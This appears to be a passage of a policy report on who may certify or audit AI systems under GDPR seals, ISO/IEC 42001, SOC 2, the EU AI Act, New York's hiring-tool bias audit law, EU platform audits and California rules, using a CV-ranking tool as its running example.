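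Access is a harder problem. Article 42 requires the applicant to give the certifier access to its own processing, but the developer of the underlying language model is not the applicant. Unless the vendor's contract with the developer provides for access, the certifier may have to rely on what the developer has published about its training data.

According to a news item carried by Europrivacy, draft guidelines that were open for comment until 30 October 2026 treat data as anonymous if nobody can isolate a person's record, link it to other records or infer information about the person. If any of these is possible, the data need further analysis.

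### Europrivacy's AI checks, which the EDPB never approved

Europrivacy once had criteria written for AI, in two groups within its *Complementary Contextual and Domain Specific Checks and Controls (CCC)* (2024). For processing based on AI, the applicant must have assessed risks including discrimination, social scoring and manipulation of the data or algorithm, and must reassess them regularly. If the applicant relies on people's consent, it must tell them that it uses AI and why. For automated decisions, someone must have tested the algorithm for discriminatory, erroneous or unjustified results. The applicant must also be able to explain the decisions and have a procedure for human intervention.

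These checks suit a CV-ranking tool better than most general data protection criteria do. They are still fairly weak, because the suggested ways to verify the algorithm's fairness are reading the documentation and test report and interviewing staff. The certifier does not have to run its own test. If a third party supplied the algorithm, the applicant needs only the supplier's documentation of its audits, tests and results. None of the AI checks covers whether anyone can extract training data from the model.

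The EDPB's October 2022 approval of Europrivacy did not cover this set of checks. In its April 2026 opinion on the scheme's updated criteria, the EDPB noted that the set no longer appeared in the documents it received. A certifier can apply the approved criteria to an AI system, as to any other technology. They cover the legal basis for processing, risk assessment, security and the right not to be subject to purely automated decisions, among other matters. Europrivacy advertises the scheme as suitable for AI, but the 2026 opinion describes no criterion specific to AI.

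ECCP also sells a scheme called AIA Cert. Europrivacy's *Certification Schemes* lists AIA Cert's basis as the AI Act, the Council of Europe's convention on AI and the OECD's AI principles. In describing AIA Cert, ECCP mentions that it also runs the seal recognised by all the national authorities, but that recognition applies to Europrivacy, not AIA Cert. AIA Cert is not a GDPR certification and gives its holder no status under the AI Act.

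Other approved schemes do not appear to fill the gap. CNIL's January 2026 map, *GDPR and Data Protection Act certifications*, labels most schemes as general-purpose and none as concerning AI. The scheme closest in subject to a CV-ranking tool is a Greek one for human resources.

### How many certificates exist

There is no public total of certificates issued. The EDPB's register had 17 entries in August 2026, but it lists schemes, not the certificates issued under them. Europrivacy publishes its certificates in a registry and treats a certificate as valid only once it appears there. Visitors must type at least three characters to search the registry, so they can check a certificate they already know about but cannot easily count them all. Europrivacy's *Happy New Year 2026* (2026) announced that "many more" certificates had followed in 2025 and that several certifiers had obtained accreditation,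 but it gave no figures.

The closest known case to a certified AI system involves Aindo, a company that generates synthetic health data, or artificial records that imitate those of real patients. Developers commonly use AI models to generate such data. Aindo's *What is Europrivacy and why does it matter?* reports that the certifier DNV issued the company a Europrivacy certificate in July 2024. The certificate covers the processing used to produce the data, and is not evidence about systems that rank, diagnose or otherwise judge people.

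### Why uptake has been slow, and why it may rise

The approval process explains part of the delay. The EDPB approved the first European seal in October 2022, more than four years after the GDPR began to apply. Certifiers then needed an accreditation procedure, and Italy's accreditation body wrote the first one for Europrivacy in February 2023, according to Europrivacy. Other schemes have also had to wait. PPC Land's *European board requires 26 changes to German data privacy certification* reports that the EDPB responded to TÜV NORD's draft criteria in July 2025 with 26 recommendations. The EDPB's document list, *Certification*, includes only eight opinions on certification criteria between December 2024 and April 2026, two of them on Europrivacy.

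Companies also had little reason to seek certification quickly. *Data Protection Certification Mechanisms* (2019), a study of Articles 42 and 43, linked uptake to economic considerations and quality, and found that businesses knew little about the available standards. A certificate costs money, covers only part of a company's processing and does not protect its holder from fines. AZOP stresses that authorities can inspect and punish a certified organisation at any time.

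The strongest reason to expect growth is international data transfers. In April 2026, the EDPB approved a version of Europrivacy that companies outside Europe can use as part of the legal safeguards for receiving personal data from Europe. This gives the certificate a legal use beyond reassuring customers. The DPO Centre, a consultancy, also sees the main practical change in cross-border work. Europrivacy's own press release, *Major Change in International Data Transfers* (2026), reports early adopters' claims that certification lowers costs and brings new revenue. In the same release, Alain Herrmann, a commissioner at Luxembourg's data protection authority, said the benefits depend on strong safeguards and effective oversight.

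The EDPB also opened the general seal to companies outside Europe that offer services to people there or monitor their behaviour. This matters for AI because many of the largest developers are American or Chinese. Such an applicant must supply a legal expert's report showing that its home country's laws do not prevent it from complying. A shorter report is enough if the EU has recognised that country's data protection as adequate for the processing in question. If the applicant does not provide satisfactory evidence, the certifier must stop at the application stage.

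### China and India: compulsory audits, fewer conditions for auditors

China and India rely mainly on compulsory audits. China's Personal Information Protection Law of 2021 requires companies to audit their own compliance regularly. Under measures in force since May 2025, a company that handles the data of more than 10 million people must do so at least every two years. It can use its own staff or hire a professional institution, but the authorities can order it to hire one in serious cases, such as a leak of more than a million people's data.

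The Chinese measures require an auditing institution to have suitable staff, premises, equipment and funds. They encourage, but do not require, it to obtain certification as an auditor. The same institution may not audit the same company more than three times in a row. China separately offers certification of personal data protection, which companies can use as a legal basis for sending data abroad. Certifiers need state approval for that work, so China controls who may certify more tightly than who may audit.

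India's Digital Personal Data Protection Act of 2023 lets the government designate "significant data fiduciaries", organisations whose use of personal data carries particular risk, for example because of its volume or sensitivity. Each must appoint an independent data auditor. The rules published in November 2025 require an audit every 12 months and a report of its significant findings to India's Data Protection Board. These duties are due to start in May 2027. The organisation must also check that its algorithmic software is unlikely to endanger people's rights.

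Neither the Indian act nor the rules require the auditor to have a degree, a minimum length of experience or an accreditation. An Indian company could therefore have its compliance with the whole act audited by someone whom Malta would not allow to evaluate a single processing operation.

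## Who may certify a company's AI management system or issue an assurance report on it?

In most countries, anyone may audit a company's AI management system and sell the company a certificate. Accreditation is voluntary for this work, and certifiers seek it mainly because customers trust it. However, only a licensed accounting firm may sign a SOC 2 report, the American accounting profession's report on a company's controls over security and related matters.

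### What ISO/IEC 42001 requires of a company

ISO/IEC 42001 (ISO/IEC, 2023) is the international standard for AI management systems, intended for organisations of any size that provide or use AI. To conform, a company must decide which activities its management system covers, adopt an AI policy and assign responsibilities. It must assess and treat the risks of its AI, and separately assess how its AI systems could affect people. It must also set objectives, monitor whether it meets them, audit itself and have senior managers review the results. When something goes wrong, it must correct the fault and deal with the cause.

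An annex to the standard lists controls, for example on the quality of training data. The company compares its own controls with this list and records in a "statement of applicability" which ones it applies and why it leaves out the others.

The vendor of a CV-ranking tool might meet these requirements with a risk assessment noting that the tool could favour men, a procedure for testing each release, and a named manager who can stop a release. The standard sets no limit on error rates or on differences between groups. ISO/IEC also avoided giving specific guidance on management processes so that companies could use their own methods.

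### How the audit runs

ISO/IEC 17021-1 and its AI supplement, ISO/IEC 42006, set the rules for the audit. NABCB, India's accreditation body, sets out the clauses of both in a checklist for certifiers, the *Artificial Intelligence Management System (AIMS) Documentation Review Report* (2026).

Before the audit, the certifier asks whether the client will withhold anything confidential, such as source code or raw data. If the certifier cannot audit the system adequately without that material, the audit has to wait until the client grants access.

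In stage one, the auditors study the documents that describe the management system and judge whether the client is ready for a full audit. The certifier reviews their report before going further. In stage two, the auditors check whether the company does what its documents describe. They interview staff, observe work and read records, using samples. At the CV vendor, they might pick three recent releases and ask for the bias tests, the manager's approval and a record of what the company did about any bad result.

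A failure to meet a requirement is a "nonconformity". The auditors must tie each one to a specific requirement and to evidence. They may not record it as an "opportunity for improvement" or suggest its cause or solution. If the nonconformity is major, meaning it undermines the management system's ability to achieve its purpose, the certifier must verify the correction before granting a certificate. If it cannot do this within six months of the end of stage two, it must repeat that stage. For a minor nonconformity, the certifier need only accept the company's plan to correct it, so a newly certified company may still have minor faults it has not yet fixed.

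People who took no part in the audit then decide whether to grant the certificate, which normally runs for three years. If the client appeals, the certifier must assign the appeal to people who neither audited the client nor made the decision. This separation protects against an auditor who has become too friendly with the client, but it protects less against commercial pressure, because the auditors and decision-makers all work for the certifier that collects the fee.

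### What ISO/IEC 42006 demands of certifiers

BSI, which is the British standards body and also sells certification, says ISO/IEC 42006 sets specific competence criteria because AI management certification is a new market. The standard also tightens the general rules on conflicts of interest and audit time.

**Conflicts of interest.** A certifier may not advise its ISO/IEC 42001 clients on managing AI, information security, data protection or risk. For example, it cannot act as the outside data protection officer of a company it certifies. It also may not carry out a client's internal audits, even if it calls them "inspections" or "assessments". Its staff may teach public courses if they give only generic, publicly available information, but they may not teach courses for a particular client. The certifier may hire individual auditors on contract but may not outsource the audit to another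 organisation.

The certifier also needs insurance, or an equivalent, in proportion to its clients' turnover. This covers failures in certification rather than product liability, so it is not meant to compensate an applicant whom the CV tool wrongly rejected.

**Technical competence.** Under the generic rule, the certifier must define the knowledge needed for each task, from reviewing the certification application to making the decision. It must also define the knowledge needed for each technical area, which can be a field of AI such as image recognition, a use such as fraud detection, or both. A team competent to audit a bank's fraud detection may therefore not be competent to audit a vendor of CV-ranking software.

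Every auditor on the audit team must be able to apply knowledge of AI, management systems and auditing. The team as a whole must understand machine learning, impact assessment, data quality, bias, the legal obligations that apply to AI and all the controls in ISO/IEC 42001's annex. It must also be able to trace signs of an incident that seriously harmed people back to the part of the management system responsible.

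**Proof of knowledge and experience.** The minimum requirements depend on the person's role:

| Role | Minimum requirements |
|---|---|
| Auditor | University-level education or training; four years' full-time work in information technology or data protection, and one year related to AI systems; 24 hours of audit training; ten audit days or three management system audits in the past five years |
| Team leader | The same, plus active participation in all stages of three management system audits, supervised by someone who has conducted at least three ISO/IEC 42001 audits |
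| Reviewer of audit reports, or member of an appeals team | The same as an auditor |
| Person who makes the decision | University-level education or training, if someone else has reviewed the report; otherwise the same as a reviewer |

Auditors need little AI experience. The required year of work "related to AI systems" need not include building or testing a model, and the rest of an auditor's career may have been in data protection. Team leaders normally need experience of three AI audits, but for up to two years after the year of publication, 2025, three information security audits can count instead. Some such exception was unavoidable, because the first team leaders had few AI audits to learn from. As a result, a specialist in information security may have led the audit for an early certificate.

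**Audit time.** Auditors' time is a large part of what a certifier sells, so a certifier can undercut its competitors by sending fewer people for fewer days. Under ISO/IEC 17021-1, certifiers write their own procedures for calculating audit time. ISO/IEC 42006 has a binding annex on audit time and another annex with worked examples. A certifier may divide the calculated time among the team but may not reduce the total. The total must include enough time for the auditors to write the report and consult one another. Time for checking the client's corrections is additional.

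The certificate must identify the version of the statement of applicability it is based on and state that it does not authorise the labelling of products, processes or services. The vendor may advertise that its management system is certified, but may not put the certifier's mark on the CV-ranking tool.

### Which accreditation bodies offer this, and what an unaccredited certificate lacks

The American accreditation body, ANAB, opened its programme for ISO/IEC 42001 in January 2024, according to ANSI, the US standards institute. Singapore opened its programme in February 2025, according to the Singapore Accreditation Council's *Launch of ISO/IEC 42001 Artificial Intelligence Management Systems Accreditation Programme (AIMS)*. UKAS's *Artificial Intelligence Management Systems (AIMS)* reports that the British body has finished its pilot and still accepts applications. In 2025, seven certifiers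 were close to UKAS accreditation and twelve more were in progress, and UKAS was observing their auditors at work in Britain, the United States, China and India.

BSI holds accreditation from ANAB, UKAS and the Dutch accreditation body, RvA (BSI, 2026). Italy's Accredia has accredited Bureau Veritas, according to the company's *ISO/IEC 42001 Certification*. India's NABCB uses its checklist to assess applicants.

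Canada accredited its first certifier, MHM Advisory, while ISO/IEC 42006, which sets rules for AI audits, was still a draft. Sartoretto (2025), in *Pilot-First Pathway to AI Management Systems Accreditation Readiness*, an article from the Standards Council of Canada, explains that a pilot had given the Council enough evidence to set its own expectations before the standard was final. MHM Advisory then had to move to the final version. The American programme also began about 18 months before that version appeared. Some accredited certificates from 2024 and early 2025 may therefore come from certifiers that no accreditor had yet checked against the final standard.

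An unaccredited certificate can look much like an accredited one. Its issuer may follow ISO/IEC 42006 closely, but no accreditation body has checked its auditors' competence, the length of its audits or whether it also sells advice to its clients. Jose Costa of MHM Advisory warns against cheap unaccredited offers for this reason. He has a commercial interest in the warning, but unaccredited certifiers do lack this check. A buyer can look up the certifier in the accreditation body's directory and should confirm that the entry covers ISO/IEC 42001, because accreditation for information security does not automatically cover AI.

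### The accountants' route: SOC 2

The American Institute of Certified Public Accountants (AICPA) created SOC 2 for companies that handle other companies' data. A SOC 2 report results from an "examination", a type of engagement defined in the accounting profession's attestation standards. In the United States, state boards license accounting firms to do this work. Software companies that help a client collect evidence and consultants who prepare the client for the examination cannot sign the report.

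The client's management describes its system and asserts that its controls meet the criteria. The accounting firm then gathers evidence and gives its opinion on these claims. The report always covers security, and the client can add availability, processing integrity, confidentiality and privacy.

In a type 1 report, the firm gives an opinion on whether the description is fair and the controls are suitably designed on a particular date. A type 2 report covers a period, often six to twelve months, and adds an opinion on whether the controls worked throughout it. It also lists the controls the firm tested, the tests and their results. If the CV vendor adopted a rule on Monday that two people must approve every software change, the firm could judge the control suitably designed in a type 1 report dated that Friday. Only a type 2 report would show whether staff followed the rule for the next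 six months.

| | ISO/IEC 42001 certificate | SOC 2 type 1 | SOC 2 type 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Issuer | A certification body, accredited or not | A licensed accounting firm | A licensed accounting firm |
| Subject | Management of AI | Design of controls, mainly over security | Design and operation of those controls |
| Result | Certificate granted or refused | Opinion, which may be unfavourable | Opinion, which may be unfavourable |
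| What a customer receives | A certificate stating its scope | The system description and the opinion | The same, with tests and results |

Certifiers issue an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate only after a positive decision, and they give the detailed audit report to the client. An accounting firm can issue a SOC 2 report with a qualified opinion, meaning that the controls meet the criteria except in stated respects, or with an adverse opinion, so having a SOC 2 report doesn't mean that a company passed. For a customer who reads it, a type 2 report is more useful than a certificate. If the firm found that two of 25 sampled software changes lacked approval, the report would include that finding, which a certificate would omit, and the customer could decide whether it matters.

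But these reports are confidential, so a job applicant will rarely see one. The usual criteria do not cover whether an AI system ranks people accurately or fairly. An accounting firm can add AI criteria to the examination, but a customer has to read the report to find out whether it did.

### Who checks the accountants

Firms in AICPA's peer review programme undergo a review every three years. According to AICPA's *Peer Review Summary* (2025), an independent reviewer studies the firm's quality controls, interviews staff and examines files from a sample of its work. If the firm performs SOC 2 examinations, the sample must include at least one. The firm's rating is "pass", "pass with deficiencies" or "fail".

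A "pass" means the firm's quality controls give reasonable assurance that it follows professional standards. A pass gives no assurance about any individual SOC 2 report, and the review may not list every engagement that fell short. The reviewer looks mostly at finished work, whereas accreditors watch some certification audits as they happen. However, an accounting firm that loses its licence can no longer sign SOC 2 reports, while a certifier can give up its accreditation and keep selling certificates.

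Neither a licence nor a "pass" is evidence that the firm understands machine learning. This matters little for a report on who can access a database of CVs, but much more if the firm has added AI criteria.

### Private AI certificates and seals

Several organisations have created certificates specifically for AI, and they usually decide who may do the assessments. HITRUST, an American organisation that certifies information security, approves outside assessors for its AI security certificate, checks their work and issues the certificate itself. IEEE, the engineers' association, authorises assessors for CertifAIEd, its AI ethics scheme.

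The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, a start-up that links certification to insurance, created the AIUC-1 standard for AI agents and approves auditors to test against it. Fairly Trained, a non-profit, wrote its own criteria and itself issues certificates to AI developers that have permission to use their training data.

Approval by a scheme's owner is weaker evidence than accreditation, because the owner gains when more companies buy its certificate. The insurance link could offset this incentive if the owner bears the insured losses when a certified system causes harm. These schemes may still examine an AI product more directly than an ISO/IEC 42001 audit does. A buyer needs to find out what the assessor tested and whether anyone other than the scheme's owner has checked the assessor.

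### Does a management certificate show anything about the model?

Good procedures do not guarantee a good model, and the rules for certifiers do not require them to test one.

Supporters of these certificates reply that a well-run company will notice and correct faults. Sartoretto similarly argues that a standard covering policy, roles, risk controls and continual improvement supports consistent outcomes over time. ISO/IEC 42006 lends some support to this argument because it requires auditors to be able to trace harmful incidents to management failures.

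How much the certificate shows depends largely on the objectives the company sets itself, because the auditors must determine whether it has achieved them. If the CV vendor's objective is to keep the difference in selection rates between men and women below a stated limit, they have to look at its figures, but if the objective is for all staff to complete a course on responsible AI, they can confirm success without seeing any rankings. The certifier must also check that the vendor has identified the controls its risk assessment calls for. This gives a good auditor grounds to object if the vendor has no control against discrimination, though a less demanding auditor might accept a vague one.

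Canada's pilot combined an audit of an organisation's management system with reviews of individual AI products and services, to test how the two kinds of evidence connect. Sartoretto says a key lesson was that ISO/IEC 42001 is "intentionally general". For higher-risk uses, the Standards Council of Canada recommends pairing it with a sector-specific scheme that adds testable criteria and sampling rules, as food safety programmes do. For hiring software, such a scheme could specify which groups to compare and how many past applications to test.

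The supporters' reply is therefore only partly right. The certificate is evidence that the company has a process for finding and fixing faults, but not that the process has found the important ones. A buyer of the CV tool should also ask for the vendor's objectives, its statement of applicability and the test results for the current version.

### Legal weight under the EU AI Act

ISO/IEC 42001 is not a harmonised standard and creates no presumption of conformity with the AI Act, even though CEN, one of the European standards organisations, adopted it unchanged as EN ISO/IEC 42001 in March 2026. According to adamleonsmith, in *prEN 18286, Artificial Intelligence*, the European Commission's AI Office indicated in May 2024 that the standard was not fully aligned with the Act, so it stayed outside the harmonisation work.

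EN 18286, the final version of the draft on quality management for providers, does carry this presumption. CEN and its sister organisation CENELEC adopted it on 12 July 2026, and it gained legal effect on 14 October, when the Commission published its reference in the EU's Official Journal, according to Digital Policy Alert. The standard's legal effect is limited to the provider's quality management system, although CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026) claims that the standard "changes everything".

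Work done for ISO/IEC 42001 is still useful. BSI's *BS EN 18286:2026* points companies that already use the older standard to a mapping between their management system and their duties under the Act. They must then fill any remaining gaps. SOC 2 reports create no presumption under the Act either, although a provider can offer one as evidence of its security controls.

The presumption comes from conforming to EN 18286 and does not require a certificate. The CV vendor can apply the standard, document that it has done so and rely on the presumption without paying a certifier.

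## What happens when a law requires an independent auditor but licenses none?

Since July 2023, New York City has required employers to get an independent bias audit of certain hiring software every year, but it does not license, register or approve the auditors. Local Law 144 of 2021, which set the requirement, covers tools that score, rank or select people for jobs and promotions. An employer must post a summary of the latest audit on its website and tell candidates that it uses the tool. Researchers and the state's chief auditor have examined how the law works in practice, so it offers unusually good evidence of what happens when auditors are unlicensed.

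### Who counts as independent

The definition is in the New York City Department of Consumer and Worker Protection's *Notice of Adoption of Final Rule* (2023). An independent auditor is a person or group that can exercise objective and impartial judgement on everything within the scope of the audit. Any of these connections disqualifies an auditor:

- involvement, past or present, in using, developing or distributing the tool
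- employment, at any point during the audit, by the tool's vendor or by an employer or agency that wants to use the tool
- a direct financial interest, or a material indirect one, in any of those companies during the audit

The rule sets no competence requirements for auditors, such as a degree, experience, an examination or adherence to a professional standard, and it does not mention accreditation. A person with no statistical training is as eligible as a statistician who has studied hiring tests for twenty years.

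The law imposes its duties on employers and employment agencies, which risk penalties of up to $1,500 per violation per day, according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC's AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026). Auditors are not licensed, so they cannot lose a licence for poor work.

The city was warned about this problem. In a January 2023 public comment on the department's page *Automated Employment Decision Tools (Updated)*, someone named Chris pointed out that auditors were becoming an industry with its own economic interests and might favour large clients. Chris asked the city to regulate auditors, as governments do in finance. The final rule made several changes in response to comments but added no requirements for auditors' skills.

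### What the audit must contain

The core of the audit is a comparison between groups. If the tool selects candidates, the auditor works out each group's selection rate, which is the share of its applicants who move forward. The auditor then calculates:

**Impact ratio = a group's selection rate ÷ the selection rate of the most selected group**

Suppose a tool moves 100 of 200 men forward (50%) and 60 of 160 women (37.5%). The impact ratio for women is 37.5 ÷ 50, or 0.75, and the ratio for men is 1.

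A CV-ranking tool usually gives scores instead. The auditor then uses the "scoring rate", the share of a group that scores above the median of the whole sample. In the rule's example, an employer scores 168 applicants for "culture fit". About 54.3% of the men and 44.7% of the women score above the median, so the ratio for women is 0.82.

The auditor must make these calculations for sex, for race or ethnicity, and for combinations such as Asian women. The auditor must also report how many people the calculations leave out because their sex or race is unknown. If a group makes up less than 2% of the data, the auditor may leave it out of the ratios but must give a reason and publish the group's size and rate.

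Small groups can still distort the result. The culture-fit example includes four Native Hawaiian or Pacific Islander men, three of whom scored above the median. They make up 2.4% of the sample, so the auditor must include them. If the fourth man had also scored above the median, their rate would have been 100%, and the ratio for Hispanic men would have fallen from 1.00 to 0.75 even though the tool treated Hispanic men the same.

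Using the median can also hide disparities among the top scorers. An employer with 168 applicants might interview only the top ten. If half the women and half the men score above the median, the ratio is 1, even if all ten top scorers are men. Holistic AI, a company that audits AI systems, warned the department in its comments that the measure could be misleading when scores cluster around two peaks.

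As a rule of thumb, American regulators have long treated a ratio below 0.8 as a sign of possible discrimination in hiring, but Local Law 144 sets no passing score. In the culture-fit example, the ratio for Asian women is 0.33. The employer could publish that figure and keep using the tool without breaking this law, though discrimination law would still apply.

The city's rules leave much to the auditor's judgement. The audit must use data from real use of the tool, but the auditor can use test data if there is too little real data for a statistically significant result. The auditor may also exclude data from particular periods if the published summary discloses this. Several employers may share an audit that pools their data, so the published ratios may not reflect what happens at any one of them. In one of the rule's examples, the vendor collects the data and gives it to the auditor. *From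 Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) notes that the rules do not specify how the auditor gets access to the algorithm, what evidence to collect or how to interpret it.

The calculations are therefore easy, but it is hard to judge whether the data are complete and representative. An unqualified auditor is most likely to make mistakes in this judgment, and these are the mistakes that readers of the published summary are least likely to notice.

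### Few employers post an audit

Wright, Muenster and colleagues (2024), in *Null Compliance*, tested whether a job applicant could find the required information. They had 155 student investigators search the websites of 391 employers. The students found audit reports from 18 employers and notices to candidates from 13.

These figures do not show that the other employers broke the law. A tool falls under the law only if the employer relies on its output alone, gives it more weight than any other criterion, or uses it to overrule other conclusions, including a person's. Employers decide for themselves whether they use a tool in any of these ways. An employer with no audit on its website may be breaking the law, may not use such a tool, or may have decided that the law doesn't cover how it uses one. Wright and colleagues call this "null compliance", because an outsider cannot tell these cases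 apart.

Nearly all the audits that Wright and colleagues found reported impact ratios above 0.8. The tools may have treated groups similarly, but an employer with a bad result has a reason to decide that the law does not cover its tool, and they suggest that this discretion may explain the pattern. The published audits are therefore poor evidence about hiring tools in general.

Groves, Metcalf and colleagues (2024) interviewed 16 experts and practitioners in algorithm auditing for *Auditing Work*. The interviewees said it was very hard to get data from employers and vendors, and they disagreed widely about who counts as a legitimate auditor. The researchers found that people calling themselves auditors performed four different roles, and concluded that the law had failed to create an effective auditing regime. Sixteen interviews cannot show how common each problem is, and people who sell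 audits gain from a stricter law. Still, a rule that lists disqualifying connections but no qualifications would likely lead to disagreement about who is an auditor.

### The State Comptroller's review

In December 2025, the New York State Comptroller published a review of the city's enforcement of the law from July 2023 to June 2025. The Comptroller's staff interviewed officials, read the department's procedures and called the city's 311 hotline posing as people with complaints. DLA Piper reports that 75% of these test calls never reached the department. Timko and Schmidt report in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements* that the hotline told one caller to complain to the employer that had supposedly broken the law.

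The department had checked 32 companies with published audits and found one problem. The Comptroller's staff examined the same companies and found at least 17 potential violations, involving audit quality, auditor independence, data and methods, and public posting. The department had not used its own enforcement workbook or consulted the city's technology office.

The 17 findings are only potential violations, and some, such as those about posting, are the employer's fault, not the auditor's. Timko and Schmidt work for a consultancy that sells these audits, so they benefit when employers worry about enforcement. But the gap between one and 17 is too wide for differences of opinion to explain, and it suggests the department would rarely have noticed a bad audit.

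The department replied that it saw no evidence of widespread non-compliance and lacked the resources to do much beyond answering complaints. The first point is weak, because an agency that depends on complaints will see little evidence if most of them never reach it.

Of the Comptroller's 13 recommendations, the department accepted ten in full and one in part. It promised to route complaints properly, monitor whether employers renew their audits each year, consult the technology office and ask for demonstrations of tools. It refused to study why so few people complain, to set up a process for finding violations without a complaint, or to investigate all the potential violations in the review. The New York City Council has also passed *Local Law No. 25* (2026), which orders a study of how such tools affect employees. None of these steps introduces a competence test for auditors.

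### Very large platforms: the client checks its auditor

The EU's Digital Services Act requires the largest online platforms and search engines to pay for an independent audit at least once a year. The audit covers all their main duties under the act, including those on recommendation algorithms and protecting children. Article 37, reproduced in Prighter's *Chapter 3 (Art. 11 — 48)*, defines independence more fully than New York does. The auditor may not have sold the platform other services related to the audited matters in the 12 months before the audit, and must commit not to do so for 12 months afterwards. It may not audit the same platform for more than ten years in a row, and its fee may not depend on the result. It must also have proven expertise in risk management, technical competence, and proven objectivity and professional ethics.

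The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2024/436* (2024) requires the platform itself to verify that the audit firm qualifies, and no public authority checks this before the audit starts. The evidence can include certifications, academic publications and experience with relevant audits. Firms may work together and pool their expertise, but each must be independent. The audit report must include the evidence of the firm's qualifications and its contract with the platform, so the Commission can examine them later.

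The regulation also bases the audit criteria on benchmarks that the platform supplies. *Beyond the Checkbox* (Solarova, Mesarčík and colleagues, 2026) shows what can result by comparing four public reports from the first round of audits: EY's on YouTube, Facebook and Instagram, and KPMG's on TikTok. One duty it examines forbids platforms to show profiling-based advertising to users they know "with reasonable certainty" to be minors. For Facebook, EY based reasonable certainty on the user's stated age, so a twelve-year-old who enters an adult's birth year counts as an adult. For YouTube, EY reported that the platform sorted minors from adults with "reasonable accuracy" but gave no method or error rate.

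KPMG was more open about its limits, stating that it lacked the evidence to determine whether TikTok's recommendations had changed properly throughout the audited period when users altered their settings. Solarova and colleagues observe that TikTok received negative conclusions where its auditor admitted such limits, while the other platforms received positive ones on thinly supported claims. If this pattern is general, platforms benefit from choosing a less candid auditor. However, the comparison rests on a single KPMG report, and TikTok's evidence may simply have been worse. Solarova and colleagues also could not see the confidential annexes, where EY may have described its tests.

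They trace the weakness to methods that accountants developed for financial records and IT controls, such as inspecting documents and interviewing managers. They propose that auditors create simulated user accounts and record what the algorithm shows those accounts. The preamble to the Commission's regulation already calls for tests of algorithmic systems, including adversarial tests.

### California: the auditor may be an employee

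California's privacy regulator has adopted rules that require businesses to have yearly cybersecurity audits if their handling of personal data poses a significant risk. The rules took effect on 1 January 2026, according to the California Office of Administrative Law's *Notice of Approval of Regulatory Action* (2025). They cover, for example, a company with revenue above $25 million that processes the personal information of at least 250,000 consumers or households in a year. They could also cover a large vendor of CV-ranking software, but the audit would examine how well the vendor protects the CVs, not how its software ranks them.

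The auditor must be a "qualified, objective, independent professional" who knows cybersecurity and how to audit it, according to Data Protection Report's *Getting ready for California's new cybersecurity audit requirements* (2026). Wilson Elser's *California's CCPA New Cybersecurity Audit Rules* adds that the auditor must follow professional standards such as those of the American Institute of Certified Public Accountants or ISO. The auditor can be an employee of the business, but the most senior internal auditor must then report to an executive who is not responsible for cybersecurity, according to Shook, Hardy & Bacon's *California Adopts Regulations on Cybersecurity Audits*. No auditor may help run the programme under audit, and the findings must rest mainly on evidence rather than the business's assertions. In ISO/IEC terms, an audit by an employee is a first-party activity regardless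 of the reporting lines.

| | New York City | EU platforms | California |
|---|---|---|---|
| Work that disqualifies the auditor | Any role in using, developing or distributing the tool | Related non-audit services within 12 months before or after the audit | Taking part in the activities under audit |
| May an employee do the audit? | No | No | Yes, with a separate reporting line |
| Required expertise | None stated | Risk management and technical competence | Cybersecurity and how to audit it |
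| Who sees the results | The public, in summary | The Commission, and the public in a non-confidential version | The business's management; the regulator receives a certification |

It is too early to judge California's approach. The first audits cover 2027, and the largest businesses have until April 2028 to certify that they have completed them. Because the rules do not require businesses to submit the audit reports, outsiders will not be able to make the kind of comparison that exposed New York's problems. The regulator is setting up its own audits division, so it may make that comparison itself.

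### Open entry or a licence?

The best argument for open entry is that a law can start working before a profession exists. New York had auditors as soon as its rules took effect, while the EU has postponed its high-risk AI rules partly because national arrangements for certifiers were late. Open entry can also keep prices down. The arithmetic in a New York audit is simple enough to automate, and Galdon Clavell and González Sendino (2025), in *What we learned while automating bias detection in AI hiring systems*, describe software that their auditing company, Eticas.ai, built to do this. A licensing board that fixed audit methods in 2023 might have shut out newcomers with better ones.

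EU law does not reserve platform audits for accountants, but this has not guaranteed variety. Two of the largest accounting firms wrote all four of the reports that Solarova and colleagues studied, and they used their profession's usual standard.

Supporters of licensing argue that an employer cannot tell a good auditor from a bad one and has little reason to try, since a cheap audit satisfies the law as well as a thorough one. The Comptroller's findings on audit quality and independence support this. A licence would exclude people with no relevant skill, and the remaining auditors would risk losing theirs if they did poor work.

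But the licence would have to require the right skills. EY and KPMG already belong to a licensed profession with detailed ethical rules, and that did not ensure that their tests of recommendation algorithms were convincing. A licence also would not have fixed New York's largest problems. Employers would still decide whether the law covers them, complaints would still be misdirected, and a tool with a ratio of 0.33 would still be legal.

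Licensing is therefore a poor first remedy for a law like New York's. The Comptroller's staff found 17 potential violations by rereading published audits, with no licensing scheme in place. A regulator could reread a sample of audits every year, require auditors to join a public register, and remove those whose work repeatedly fails. This would leave the field open to new auditors. It would also give auditors a reason to be careful, but only if the regulator employs people who can recognise a bad audit.

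## What must an AI auditor know and be able to inspect, and who tests this?

To recognise a bad audit, a regulator needs to know what a competent auditor would have checked. There is no agreement on this for AI, but the UK government's *Trusted third-party AI assurance roadmap* (2025) gives a partial answer. The roadmap, a plan for the British industry that sells outside checks on AI systems, draws on research into auditors' skills by the government and the Alan Turing Institute, the national institute for data science and AI.

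### Why audits need teams

The research found that everyone who audits AI needs to know about risks and how to reduce them, about legal and ethical requirements, and about the sector that uses the system. Auditors must also be able to judge a system's wider effects on society, and those who test systems need technical knowledge as well. An audit of the CV-ranking tool, for instance, could draw on six fields:

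| Field | What the auditor could use it for |
|---|---|
| Law | Deciding which groups to compare and which rules apply to the tool |
| Statistics | Telling a real difference between groups from chance in a small sample |
| Machine learning | Finding out whether the model infers applicants' sex from hobbies or career breaks |
| Security | Checking whether applicants can raise their scores by hiding instructions in a CV |
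| Recruitment | Judging whether high scores go to people who would do the job well |
| Audit method | Choosing samples, keeping evidence and tying each finding to a requirement |

Few people know all six fields well. British assurance firms, especially small ones, reported struggling to attract and keep staff with the right skills. They mostly train auditors themselves, because outside courses are expensive and often of little practical use. People who audit a company's governance need more skill in leadership and strategy, while those who test its systems need deeper technical knowledge.

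ISO/IEC 42006, the standard for bodies that certify AI management systems, requires some knowledge of each auditor and more of the team as a whole. Some judgements also need two specialists working together. *A Chain Is Only as Strong as Its Weakest Link* (Davis, Martin and Moon, 2026) cites a method for auditing AI that reads medical scans, in which a radiologist and a data scientist spend hours going through every case the AI got wrong. The radiologist can judge how dangerous an error is, and the data scientist can look for its cause.

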